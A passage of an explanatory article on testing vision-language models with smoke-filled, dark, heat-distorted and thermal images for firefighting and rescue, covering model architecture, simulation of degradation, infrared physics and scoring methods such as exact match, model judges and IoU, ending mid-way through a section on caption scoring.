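# Evaluating vision-language models on smoke-filled, dark and heat-distorted images in safety-critical work

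## Vision-language models in smoke, darkness and heat

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a VLM might receive a frame from the helmet camera of a firefighter crawling into a smoke-filled room, with the question "Is the exit door visible through the smoke?" The right answer here is "No, the door is occluded by dense smoke." This question and answer come from *Fire360* (Tiwari, Masoud and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on video of firefighter training. The best of four models answered 53.8% of such questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for human experts.

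The expected answer is that smoke hides the door, which is different from saying that the room has no door. A useless model that answered "no" to every question would also get this one right.

Most tests of VLMs use clear pictures, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will perform in a room like this one. Degradation is any loss of visual evidence between the scene and the model, for example from smoke, darkness, blur or sensor noise. Testing under degradation is difficult because the way a VLM turns pixels into words lets it produce a fluent answer whether or not the picture supports one.

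### From picture to answer

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the usual design as a chain of functions:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image and σ is the question. The innermost step, ψ, is the image encoder, a neural network that divides the image into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. LLaVA, an open model that researchers often use for this kind of study, produces 576 patches with 1,024 numbers each. The connector, CONN, then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words, which in LLaVA is a list of 4,096 numbers. These converted lists are called visual tokens, or image tokens. Some connectors also shorten the sequence. The one in Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one, so 576 patches become 144 tokens.

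φ turns the words of the question into a second set of tokens, and FLAT joins the two sets end to end. The language model, LM, passes the combined sequence through a stack of layers and generates the answer by repeatedly predicting the next token.

Gemma 4 12B departs from this plan because it has no image encoder. A single linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into its language model, as Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. Across the seven models they compared, the number of image tokens ranged from a median of 70 in Qwen3.5-9B to 576 in LLaVA-1.5. A door that fills 2% of the picture would get one or two tokens in Qwen3.5-9B and eleven or twelve in LLaVA-1.5.

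### Where the evidence goes missing

In a burning room, most of the loss of visual information happens before any computation. Smoke scatters and absorbs light before it reaches the lens. In the dark, too little light reaches the sensor, so random noise makes up more of the signal. The Fire360 camera records 3840 by 1920 pixels, but the benchmark's preprocessing then shrinks the image to 512 by 512 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A full panorama at that size has about 1/28 as many pixels as the original.

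The connector can lose detail even from a clear photograph. Li and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the encoder's output from the connector's, and marked the image patches that it reconstructed badly. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered 18, and several of the badly reconstructed patches lay on the part of the picture that held the answer. A faint door edge in smoke can presumably lose less detail before the model misses it.

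Damage to the image tokens carries over into the language model. Bhutani and colleagues tested how far into the network that damage can still be repaired. They made blurred, noisy and darkened copies of photographs and kept the questions that a model answered correctly on the original but wrongly on the copy. They then reran the model on the copy, replacing image tokens at a chosen point in the network with their values from the original. If the model then answered correctly, the damage was still repairable at that point.

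The answers depended on surprisingly few tokens. In four models with an image encoder, restoring 12 to 23 well-chosen tokens recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many to do the same. This suggests that a small plume in the wrong place could do as much harm as a general haze, though the experiments did not test that.

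The repair also worked less well at later layers. Restoring every image token at the first language-model layer tested recovered 92–100% of the lost answers, but restoring them at the last layer recovered 0–2%. Recovery fell below half between 31% and 55% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

In between, the tokens of the question take up the visual information. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, gave a model an image of pure noise but pasted in the text-token values from a run on the real photograph. Accuracy was still 81.9% or higher on every task. So once a misreading of a smoky patch has passed into the text tokens, correcting the image tokens is too late to remove it. Bhutani and colleagues worked with artificial damage, not smoke. Their method locates the harm but does not fix it, and it needs a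 clean photograph of the same scene, which a fire crew does not have.

When the image tokens hold too little information, the language model still predicts the next word by relying on its language prior, which is what it expects from its training text, such as that rooms have doors and firefighters wear masks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured the effect of this prior by removing the images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of questions correctly on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test of image understanding, and about 42% without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic subjects with ten options per question, its score fell only from 35.2% to about 24%, where blind guessing would give 10%. A model can therefore score well above chance on degraded images without using them.

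A vision-language model can answer wrongly because it can't see something clearly or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Judging whether a firefighter has sealed a gas mask, for example, takes both a view of the mask and some knowledge of what a good seal looks like. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use follow-up questions to separate the two causes. When a model answered wrongly about a pictured animal or landmark, they checked whether it could recognise the subject, and if it could, they named the subject and asked again. They also degraded pictures step by step until the model stopped recognising the subject, and counted those cases as failures of visual evidence. None of their pictures showed a fire, but the distinction still applies to fire scenes, because a better camera helps with failures to see but not with missing knowledge.

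### Three meanings of thermal distortion

Tiwari and colleagues use the terms "thermal distortion" and "thermal blur", but phrases like these can refer to at least three different things.

Heat shimmer occurs near a fire because hot and cool air mix constantly, and hot air bends light less than cool air does. Light from a door frame therefore reaches an ordinary camera by a slightly different path from one moment to the next. Straight edges ripple and fine detail blurs. The door's colour and brightness stay roughly the same, but its parts seem to shift by a few pixels.

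VLMs may be more sensitive to heat shimmer than a person would guess. Saxena and colleagues tested glass blur, which shuffles pixels over short distances and roughly resembles shimmer, though they did not simulate shimmer itself. Mild glass blur lowered the models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening, which looks much worse to the eye.

Fire also changes the objects themselves, melting helmets, charring hoses and covering masks in soot. Cleaning up the image will not help, because a melted helmet does not look much like a helmet even in a sharp daylight photograph. Fire360 has a separate task for this problem, transformed object retrieval (TOR), in which a model gets a picture of an intact object and must find a fire-damaged one of the same kind in a different scene.

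Infrared images are another matter again. A thermal image is a picture made from the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, and its values stand for temperature and not colour. Long-wave infrared gets through smoke much better than visible light does, which is why fire crews carry thermal cameras. But the pictures have oddities of their own:

- A door and a wall at the same temperature merge, and so do the letters and the background of an exit sign.
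- Ordinary window glass blocks long-wave infrared, so a window looks like a solid panel, sometimes with the reflection of a warm person in it.
- Any colours come from a palette in the camera's software. A white shape may be hot, and nothing in the picture shows whether it is pale.

A model that learned mostly from ordinary photographs could misread all of these without any smoke in the way.

Fire360 covers heat shimmer and fire damage but not infrared. Tiwari and colleagues filmed with a Ricoh Theta V, a 360-degree camera that records visible light. Their annotations include temperature zones, such as "extreme" for a ceiling, but these are an annotator's labels, not camera readings. A good score on Fire360 would therefore be no evidence of how well a model interprets images from the thermal cameras that crews already use.

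### Who would rely on the answers, and what errors cost

Fire crews are the obvious users, and Tiwari and colleagues have in mind training, decision support and awareness of surroundings. Search-and-rescue teams look for people at night or through dust, often from a drone. Wildfire watchers look for a thin column of smoke on a distant ridge, so smoke is their target, and haze or low cloud can obscure it. Robots go into buildings that are too hot or unstable for people. Vehicles at night have to detect pedestrians beyond the headlights with about a second to react, whereas an instructor reviewing training footage can pause and look again.

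For all of them, one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If a model reports an empty bedroom when a child is lying behind the bed, the crew may move on and the child may die. If it reports a person where there is only a rolled-up carpet, the crew loses a minute or so and some of the air in their tanks. That mistake is usually less harmful, though it keeps the crew in danger longer and somebody may be waiting in the next room. For the exit door, a false "yes" is worse because it can send a firefighter towards a wall, whereas a false "no" delays them.

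A model can have high accuracy and still miss every victim. If five of 100 rooms contain a victim, a model that reports "nobody" every time is right in 95% of them.

False alarms add up when a model runs continuously. A wildfire camera that takes one picture a minute takes 1,440 a day. If the model wrongly reports smoke in 1% of them, that camera raises about 14 false alarms a day, and the people on duty may well stop checking them. A rate that is tolerable for a crew searching one house could be too high for a network of cameras.

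It is hard to say how many injuries better machine vision could prevent. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US nonprofit that writes fire codes and collects statistics, put the number of US firefighter injuries in 2024 at 53,575, down 15% from 2023. According to NFPA's *United States Firefighter Injuries in 2024* (2026), 30% of them, or roughly 16,000, occurred at the scene of a fire.

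Tiwari and colleagues quote the association's higher totals for 2022 and 2023 and write that such injuries are often due to breakdowns in situational perception. The published causes give that claim little support. Campbell's *Firefighter Injuries on the Fireground, 2018-2022* (2024) attributes 54% of fireground injuries to two causes: overexertion or strain, and exposure to hazards such as heat and smoke. It mentions darkness only as a factor that "may play a role", along with disturbed sleep, in the high number of injuries relative to fires between midnight and 8 a.m.

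Poor visibility is a more plausible cause of falls, jumps and slips, which made up 22% of fireground injuries in 2022 according to the NFPA Journal (2024). But this category does not separate people who could not see the floor from people who slipped because it was wet.

Deaths follow a similar pattern. The National Volunteer Fire Council's *NFPA Releases Report on Fatal Firefighter Injuries in the U.S. for 2025* reports 83 deaths that year. Heart attacks accounted for 45, and five firefighters died after becoming caught or trapped. Particular jobs, like finding a victim or a way out, are a better reason to test VLMs in smoke than the injury total.

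### Earlier tests on damaged pictures

Before VLMs came into wide use, researchers were already testing image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, on deliberately damaged pictures. ImageNet-C, published by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in 2019, adds artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ordinary photographs in graded steps to measure how quickly accuracy falls as the damage grows. Saxena and colleagues later applied this approach to VLMs, testing 11 models on 42 kinds of damage at three severity levels each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. The severity levels were a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest losses, up to 34 percentage points, came from resampling and warping the image rather than from the damage that looks worst. Their weather effects are fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter, and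 none simulates smoke. For Fire360, Tiwari and colleagues instead filmed real smoke in training exercises and then graded its density from 1 to 5.

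## Recording or simulating the degraded images

A test of a VLM in smoke or darkness needs degraded images, and preferably a clean version of each. With both versions, a tester can ask the same question about each and calculate the accuracy drop, which is the share of correct answers on clean images minus the share on degraded ones, in percentage points. Without the clean version, the tester cannot tell whether the degradation caused a wrong answer or the model would have got the question wrong anyway.

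Researchers can record real smoke, as Tiwari and colleagues did at firefighter training, or fill a room using a smoke machine. They can digitally alter clean photographs, as Saxena and colleagues did. They can also build a three-dimensional model of a building and render it, computing the picture a camera inside would take.

| Method | Realism | Control over severity | Clean version of the same view | Cost and danger |
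|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a real fire | High | Little | Only with a fixed camera, and then approximate | Months of preparation and a fire crew on site |
| Recording machine smoke | Real smoke, but no flames or heat | Some, as the smoke builds up | Yes, if nothing in the room moves | Moderate |
| Altering clean photographs | Depends on the method | Exact for formulas, loose for AI image editors | Always | Very low |
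| Rendering a simulated scene | Limited by the models of the room and the smoke | Exact | Always, with exact distances and object positions | Work to build the scenes, then low |

### Recording real smoke

Filming a real fire takes a lot of time and labor. For *FireDesmoke*, Hsu and Jian (2026) wanted matching smoky and clear pictures for a neural network that removes smoke. Getting permission to use a fire department's training ground took about two months, and scheduling took about another month. On the day, four firefighters with a fire engine burned wood, paper, grass, old clothing and gasoline, while fixed cameras recorded the front of one building from two positions. Eight to nine hours on site produced about 40 minutes of fire.

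The fire department chose the fuel, the camera positions and when the fire could grow, so the researchers could not set the smoke density. The human-shaped targets were mannequins and cut-outs rather than people. A recording like this can't include a real casualty, which is what a search crew most needs to find. The clean versions are also approximate, because firelight, water spray and moving staff kept changing the scene. Hsu and Jian therefore paired each smoky test frame with a clear frame from another moment and matched the exposure.

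A smoke machine avoids most of this trouble. For *SmokeBench*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) filled 43 indoor scenes with smoke from a machine and from smoke pellets. They sealed the doors and windows, removed objects light enough for the airflow to move, and recorded a clear view before starting the machine. They then took a frame from the video every two seconds until the smoke completely hid the background, giving them images of the same room at steadily rising smoke densities. *Seeing Through Smoke* (2026) describes a similar set-up for surgery, with animal tissue in a sealed chamber. A machine adds smoke and a suction pump removes it, so the images go from clear to dense smoke and back.

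Jin and colleagues discarded frames that barely differed from their neighbours, including ones that smoke had filled completely. That makes sense for training a network to remove smoke, but a test of VLMs should keep some of the completely filled ones, because "I cannot tell" is the right answer to a question about what they show.

Machine smoke also spreads differently from the smoke of an open fire. Hsu and Jian measured how much of the picture had lost at least a tenth of its light to smoke. The share was 96% or more in two machine-smoke datasets, one of them SmokeBench, and 51% in smoky image crops from their own fire. In the crops from the real fire, areas where smoke blocked more than half the light made up 23% of the picture but accounted for 68% of the smoke's total change to the image.

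In a test, patchy smoke may make a question about a door behind the plume impossible while a question about a door outside it stays easy, whereas an even haze makes every question somewhat harder. Part of the contrast comes from the setting, because Hsu and Jian filmed outdoors, where wind breaks smoke up. A closed room on fire may fill with smoke more like the rooms in SmokeBench.

### The smoke formula

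Many simulations add smoke with a formula from research on atmospheric haze:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d)

- I is the brightness of a pixel in the smoky picture.
- J is the brightness that the same pixel would have without smoke.
- t is the transmission, the fraction of light from the surface that gets through the smoke to the camera. It runs from 0 to 1.
- A is the brightness of the smoke itself, from light that it scatters towards the camera.
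- β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the smoke removes light per metre.
- d is the distance from the camera to the surface, in metres.

Smoke therefore dims a surface and adds scattered light over it. This added light is the same for two surfaces at the same distance, so it cancels out when one brightness is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is t times the original, so contrast shrinks exponentially with distance.

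*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to add smoke to simulated buildings. It sets the smoke's density by the visibility V, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β = −ln(0.05)/V, or about 3/V. For the densest smoke, V is 2.5 metres and β is about 1.2 per metre.

Suppose a white door frame has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the dark wall around it has 80, a difference of 120 levels. Seen through the smoke from 1 metre, 30% of that difference remains, or 36 levels. At 2.5 metres, 5% remains, or 6 levels. At 5 metres, only 0.25% remains, or 0.3 of a level, and even the full range from black to white would shrink to 0.6 of a level. The usual 8-bit image stores only whole levels, so the frame and the wall will usually get the same value, and neither a person nor a model can then find the door.

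The 5% threshold is a convention, and some authors use 2% instead. At 2%, a visibility of 2.5 metres would mean a β of about 1.6, so a severity level given only in metres is ambiguous.

Fire-safety engineers use the same β, which *Extinction coefficients from aerosol measurements* (2023) describes as the key quantity for visibility. It equals the mass of smoke in a cubic metre times a coefficient for how much light each gram blocks. Fire models commonly set that coefficient at 8.7 square metres per gram for flaming fires. At that value, 0.14 grams of smoke particles per cubic metre cut visibility to 2.5 metres.

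The engineers usually convert β into a viewing distance with Jin's law, named after the fire researcher Tadahisa Jin (not the Jin of SmokeBench). The distance is about 3/β for a sign that reflects light and 8/β for one lit from inside, or 2.5 and 6.7 metres in the example's smoke. A question about a lit exit sign is therefore much easier than one about an unlit door at the same severity level. *A waypoint based approach to visibility in performance based fire safety design* (2024) notes that the law is purely empirical and would give infinite visibility in clean air.

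### Where real smoke departs from the formula

The simple form of the formula has one β for the whole scene, but hot smoke rises and collects under the ceiling, which is one reason crews crawl. La Malfa and colleagues approximate this with two layers. Their smoke is 2.5 times as dense above 1.9 metres as below, and its density also varies by up to 25% from place to place.

For uneven smoke, β·d becomes a sum over short stretches of the line of sight. In the mildest setting, with a visibility of 10 metres, β is about 0.3 in the lower layer and 0.75 in the upper one. If a crawling firefighter looks up at an exit sign through 3 metres of the lower layer and 1 metre of the upper, the sum is 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.65, so 19% of the contrast survives. If the lower layer filled the whole room, 30% would survive.

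The brightness of the smoke, A, also varies. Smoke near flames glows orange, and a helmet lamp lights up the smoke just in front of it. Jin and colleagues leave absorption out of their model because they consider scattering the main effect in visible light. Their model suits pale smoke, such as that from their machine, but black soot from flames absorbs much of the light, so A is low and the picture gets darker instead of paler.

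Real smoke also moves, so a door may show through a gap for half a second. This could help a model that receives video but not one that receives a single frame.

Hsu and Jian handle several of these problems by letting t and A differ from pixel to pixel. They also multiply the whole right-hand side of the formula by an exposure factor for each frame, because firelight keeps changing the exposure. They use the formula to estimate the smoke from each smoky frame and its clear reference, and then to add that smoke to unrelated photographs. The smoke in the resulting images has a real outline, and each image has an exact clean version.

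The artificial smoke made for comparison had the same mix of thin and dense pixels, but arranged in a random noise pattern. Its denser parts typically broke into 25 separate patches, compared with 6 for the real smoke. The smoke-removal network also did slightly better on real fire after training with the real outlines, with pixel errors about 5% smaller in dense smoke. Because the gain is modest, the outline may matter less than it appears to, at least for smoke removal.

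Transferred smoke keeps its position in the frame whatever the new photograph shows, so it can cover a chair one metre away and leave the far wall clear. The formula with distances would avoid this, but an ordinary photograph does not record how far away each surface is. A rendered scene has exact distances, but the realism of its smoke depends on the simulation. Jin and colleagues argue that smoke from rendering software such as Blender has too few settings to reproduce how heat drives real smoke.

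AI image editors offer another way to alter a photograph. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made 2,596 of their 7,183 test examples this way. Each instruction to the editor named one change, such as a patch of glare or a cluttered table, and listed what had to stay the same. Pairs of original and edited images show the accuracy drop directly. On the same scenes and questions, the Qwen3.6 models' accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. The benchmark covers 16 kinds of difficulty, but smoke is not among them. An editor can also change the object that the question is about, and Wu and colleagues say that synthetic examples cannot fully replace natural ones.

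### Simulating darkness

Making a photograph dark takes more than dividing its pixel values, because those values are not proportional to light. Cameras apply gamma encoding, which gives dark tones a larger share of the 256 available levels. The stored value is roughly proportional to the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a test of VLMs in dim homes, therefore dim their images in linear light:

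1. Divide the pixel value by 255 and raise it to the power 2.2, which undoes the gamma encoding.
2. Multiply by 2 to the power −ΔEV. EV stands for exposure value, and each step of 1 halves the light.
3. Raise the result to the power 1/2.2, multiply by 255 and round to a whole number.

For a mid-grey pixel with a value of 128 and a ΔEV of 6, step 1 gives about 0.22, step 2 divides this by 64 to give 0.0034, and step 3 gives 19. Dividing the stored value by 64 directly would give 2, which is far too dark.

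At the five severity levels that Park and colleagues use, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| ΔEV | Light remaining | A pixel of 128 becomes about | A pixel of 255 becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 68 | 136 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 36 | 72 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 19 | 39 |
| 7.5 | 1/181 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 8 | 15 |

At a ΔEV of 9, the range from black to white shrinks to 16 levels, from 0 to 15. Brightening the image afterwards spreads those levels out but can't separate shades that rounding has merged.

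A real dark photograph is also noisy. For a second version of each image, Park and colleagues convert the picture back into an estimate of the raw sensor data and add four kinds of noise:

- Shot noise comes from the light itself, which arrives as separate photons in randomly varying numbers. The typical variation is the square root of the expected number, so it is 1% for 10,000 photons but 20% for 25.
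- Read noise is random error from the electronics that read the sensor, and it can add a colour cast.
- Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row together, which produces horizontal bands.
- Quantization noise is the rounding error when the camera turns a continuous signal into whole numbers.

The noisy data then go through the camera's usual colour processing, the dimming and the gamma encoding. Because the dimming comes after the noise is added, it scales the scene and the noise down together. A tester can therefore set the brightness separately from the relative noise level. In a real camera the two are linked, because less light means more noise relative to the signal.

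La Malfa and colleagues apply the effects of low light in the order they occur physically. They dim the lamps of a simulated building, add shot and read noise, and then brighten the picture as a camera's automatic gain would. Their darkest setting leaves 1/400 of normal light, a ΔEV of about 8.6. This takes a typical office from 400 lux to 1 lux, the minimum that safety codes set for emergency escape routes.

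A pixel that would be pure white in normal light then collects 12.5 electrons instead of 5,000. Shot noise is about 3.5 electrons and read noise is 3, which combine to 4.6, so the signal is less than three times the noise. The gain multiplies the brightness by up to 16 but multiplies the noise by the same factor.

At about the same light level, one simulation produces a nearly black picture and the other a brighter, grainier one. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so the brighter picture is probably closer to what a robot or helmet camera would record.

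### What an infrared camera records

An infrared camera needs no lamp because it records mainly the radiation that warm surfaces emit rather than light they reflect. Objects at room temperature emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while visible light has wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. Firefighters' thermal cameras usually detect long-wave infrared, from about 8 to 14 micrometres.

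The US Forest Service's Fire Lab points out that the sensor measures energy, not temperature. The energy depends on a surface's temperature and its emissivity, which is how much the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Skin, wood and matt paint have emissivities of around 0.9. Polished metal can be below 0.1 and mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings, so a hot steel door handle may look cool. A single pixel can also cover areas at different temperatures, such as burning and unburnt ground on a hillside, in which case no single temperature is correct for it.

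Long-wave infrared gets through much smoke because the particles are small compared with its wavelength. In early fire smoke they are roughly 0.1 to 0.3 micrometres across, according to Jin and colleagues. Particles of this size strongly scatter visible light, which has a wavelength close to their width, but they disturb long-wave infrared much less because its wavelength is at least 25 times their width. *Application of Mid-Wave and Long-Wave IR Imaging in Large-Scale Rack-Storage Fires* recommends wavelengths that are long compared with the soot particles for the same reason.

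For small soot particles, β is roughly inversely proportional to wavelength. The smoke in the earlier example had a β of 1.2 in visible light, so its β would be about 0.07 at 10 micrometres. At 5 metres, about 70% of the contrast would remain in infrared, compared with 0.25% in visible light. The true figure depends on the fuel and on how the soot clumps together. Widmann, Yang and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Measurement of Soot Extinction Coefficients* that fire models needed such data to calculate how infrared radiation travels through a fire.

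Long-wave thermal cameras can produce images through smoke and condensed water vapour, but soot inside flames weakens the signal, according to a research summary from SPIE, a society for optics. The Fire Lab says clouds are just as opaque in thermal infrared as in visible light. Both can be true if the vapour in the SPIE summary was thin or its droplets were small. Cloud droplets are often about 10 micrometres across, which is about the wavelength these cameras detect, so thick steam or hose spray could block the view of a thermal camera that works well in smoke.

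Hot smoke also emits infrared radiation. The smoke formula still applies, with A now standing for this radiation. Simulating a thermal image therefore requires the smoke's temperature as well as its density.

Glass blocks long-wave infrared because the bonds between its silicon and oxygen atoms vibrate at the same frequencies and absorb it. FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, explains in a handbook that the glass in ordinary lenses transmits infrared too poorly to use, so long-wave lenses are typically made of germanium. A tester should therefore not put a thermal camera behind a protective glass cover.

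A colour photograph contains none of this information. *HorusEye* (Yara, 2026) made its "thermal" test images by converting colour photographs to grey, which takes a weighted average of red, green and blue, so the images still show reflected light. A white cup of cold water stays brighter than a black mug of hot coffee, whereas a thermal camera set to show heat as white would show the mug as brighter. Two identical doors look the same in grey even if there is a fire behind one of them. A low score on such images may show that a model depends on colour, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on images from a thermal camera. Testing that requires real thermal recordings, or a rendered scene in which every surface has a temperature and an emissivity.

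### Checking a simulation

The most direct way to check a simulated image is to compare it with a real degraded photograph of the same view. Park and colleagues used pairs of indoor photographs that showed the same view in normal and low light. They darkened the normal-light photograph with and without their simulated sensor noise, then compared both versions with the real low-light photograph.

Adding the noise made the simulated images only slightly closer to the real ones overall. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of similarity, rose from 25.39 to 26.06 decibels, which corresponds to a drop in typical pixel error from about 14 levels to 13. The noise pattern improved much more, as its divergence from real noise, where 0 means identical, fell from 14.8 to 3.3. All the photographs came from one camera model, so the simulated noise might match other sensors less well.

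Similar-looking pictures don't guarantee similar test results. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models that label every pixel of a street scene and compared their scores on artificially damaged pictures with their scores in real bad weather and at night. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the correlation was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, the condition most like smoke. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

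Their correlation for darkness was even lower, at 0.270, but we can't conclude much from it about Park and colleagues' method, because the artificial damage in that comparison was a standard "brightness" change that makes pictures brighter, and it included no sensor noise. The fog result is more worrying because it suggests that models could rank differently in simulated smoke than in real smoke, although nobody has shown this for VLMs.

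Anyone simulating degraded images also needs to check how much each severity level hides. La Malfa and colleagues used contrast and noise thresholds to count how many of 117 large objects stayed detectable from fixed viewpoints. In smoke with a visibility of 10, 5 and 2.5 metres, the counts were 113, 78 and 30. In their two levels of darkness, the counts were 109 and 104. The strongest smoke therefore hid about three-quarters of the objects and the strongest darkness only a ninth, so the two strongest levels are far from equally severe. These counts come from a calculation, not from people looking at the pictures.

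People have to confirm that an edited image still contains the answer. Wu and colleagues had annotators check that the intended difficulty was visible in every edited picture, that the question still made sense, and that the recorded answer was still correct. They relabelled the target where an edit had moved or covered it.

For darkness, Park and colleagues asked people questions about scenes from 32 homes. People scored 85.1% in normal light, 74.2% at a ΔEV of 4 and 50.7% at 7.5, where they evidently could not make out many of the answers. GPT-4o scored higher at that level, with 66.8%. It may have guessed well from its language prior, but it also receives pixel values as numbers, and values of 5 and 12 are still distinct in the file even though both look black on a screen.

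People who check dark images should therefore be able to brighten them and should not have seen the clean versions, because someone who already knows where a door is can find it from a much fainter trace. If several of them still cannot answer, the image can stay in the test with "cannot tell" as the correct answer.

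## Choosing tasks, scores and controls

A tester has to decide what to ask the model and how to score its answers. Fire360 includes four common kinds of task: answering questions, locating objects, describing actions and judging whether a procedure is safe. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might locate a ladder in thick smoke but misjudge whether a firefighter is holding it correctly. The usual scores for these tasks also have weaknesses that matter more when the image is poor.

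### Answering questions

Question answering is the most flexible task, because a question can single out one fact, such as whether a door is visible. But the wording can reveal information about the image. For example, the Fire360 question "Is there a victim behind the collapsed beam?" reveals that the picture contains a collapsed beam, a hint that a crew looking into an unfamiliar room wouldn't have.

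Tiwari and colleagues mark answers by exact match, so an answer is correct only if it is identical to the reference. This works for "yes", "no" or the letter of an option, but it is too strict for sentences. If the reference is "No, the door is occluded by dense smoke", then "No, thick smoke is hiding the door" scores zero. According to *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025), exact match often rejects answers that a person would accept, and yes/no questions are the easiest to mark.

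Many testers therefore use a second language model as a judge. *VISTAQA* (2026) instructs its judge to accept paraphrases but reject a wrong object or count. When a question asks about something that is not in the picture, the judge accepts either "it is not there" or "the image does not show whether it is there". This rule would be dangerous in smoke, because the first answer could turn a crew away from an exit door they cannot see. The rules in *SIEVES* (2026) are too strict, because they mark every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, even "there is no answer". A test in smoke needs its own rule that accepts "cannot tell" and rejects "no door" when smoke hides the exit.

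Model judges also make mistakes. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compared them with people on 100 answers. Two of the judges leaned towards "incorrect" and one towards "correct", so people should mark at least a sample of the answers.

Multiple-choice questions remove the need for a judge, but models can guess correctly, and the layout of the options can affect their scores. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 48 layouts, changing only the labels (such as A, a or 1), the punctuation around the labels and the marks between options. On one question set, LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first when the layout changed, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points. The largest drop from image damage in the tests by Saxena and colleagues was smaller, at 34 points.

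Part of the cause is that some models' tokenizers merge a bracket and a letter, as in "(A", into one token, so the bare letter the model has to output never appears in its input. Newer models vary less, but GPT-5.2-mini still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% on another set. A four-point gap between two models could therefore come from the layout alone.

Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and asked for free-text answers. They compared the models' multiple-choice and free-text rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.09, 0.52 and 0.67 on three question sets. A tester who cares about free-text answers should therefore test them directly, even though they are harder to mark.

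### Locating objects

In a localization task, the model draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around an object. A correct box is harder to guess from a language prior than a correct "yes" or "no", so it is better evidence that the model detected the object in the image.

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 to 1, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 0.5 as the common threshold for a correct box. Suppose a helmet fills a square 100 pixels wide and the model's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far left. The overlap is 9,000 pixels and the total area is 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. If the helmet is farther away and only 24 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.41, which is below the threshold, but the box would still lead a rescuer to the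 helmet. For such cases, *Same Scene, Different Story* (2026) adds a more forgiving measure that gives credit if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the true one.

Researchers often report only the mean IoU over all objects, which can hide complete misses. In *Beyond Answering* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had a mean IoU of 0.635 on 37 objects in ordinary photographs. It drew boxes for only 26 of them, with a mean IoU of 0.903, and the other 11 counted as zero. A model that drew loose boxes around all 37 could have had the same overall mean, but if the objects were casualties, Qwen3.5-9B would have missed almost a third of them. AURA 2.0, which was built on Qwen3.5-9B, drew all 37 boxes with a mean IoU of 0.906.

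Reporting the share of results in each IoU range avoids this. For example, *IoU-PD* (2026) reports that 11.4% of one model's boxes scored below 0.5 and 35.7% scored 0.95 or above. For a rescue task, the number of objects with no box should be reported separately.

IoU also gives zero to every box that misses the object, however near or far it is. Generalized IoU (GIoU) takes the distance into account:

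GIoU = IoU − (area of C outside both boxes ÷ area of C)

C is the smallest rectangle that encloses both boxes. If two boxes, each 100 pixels square, are side by side and 100 pixels apart, a third of C is empty, so the GIoU is −0.33. If they are 800 pixels apart, it is −0.8. *Same Scene, Different Story* scores a missing box as −1. Distinguishing near misses from far ones is useful for a search robot, because a near miss may still bring the victim into the camera's view.

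A test also needs images without the target object. Every frame in Fire360's localization task contains a target, so the task doesn't penalize a model that always draws a box. In *Beyond Answering*, AURA 2.0 had better coverage than Qwen3.5-9B but drew boxes for 2 of 13 absent objects, while Qwen3.5-9B drew none. The trade-off is larger in *AgroVG* (2026), a test on farm images. PixelLM-7B never correctly reported that a target was absent. SAM 3 did so 93.4% of the time, but on images with one target, its mean IoU was 9.3%, compared with 28.7% for PixelLM-7B. Averaging the scores for locating targets and recognizing their absence would hide which kind of error a crew should expect.

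### Describing actions

Captioning tests what a model reports when no question directs it to a particular object. With video, it also tests whether the model recognises actions and gets their order right.

Tiwari and colleagues use BLEU-4, a score from machine translation that compares a caption with a reference caption. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the caption's word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, with a penalty if the caption is shorter than the reference.

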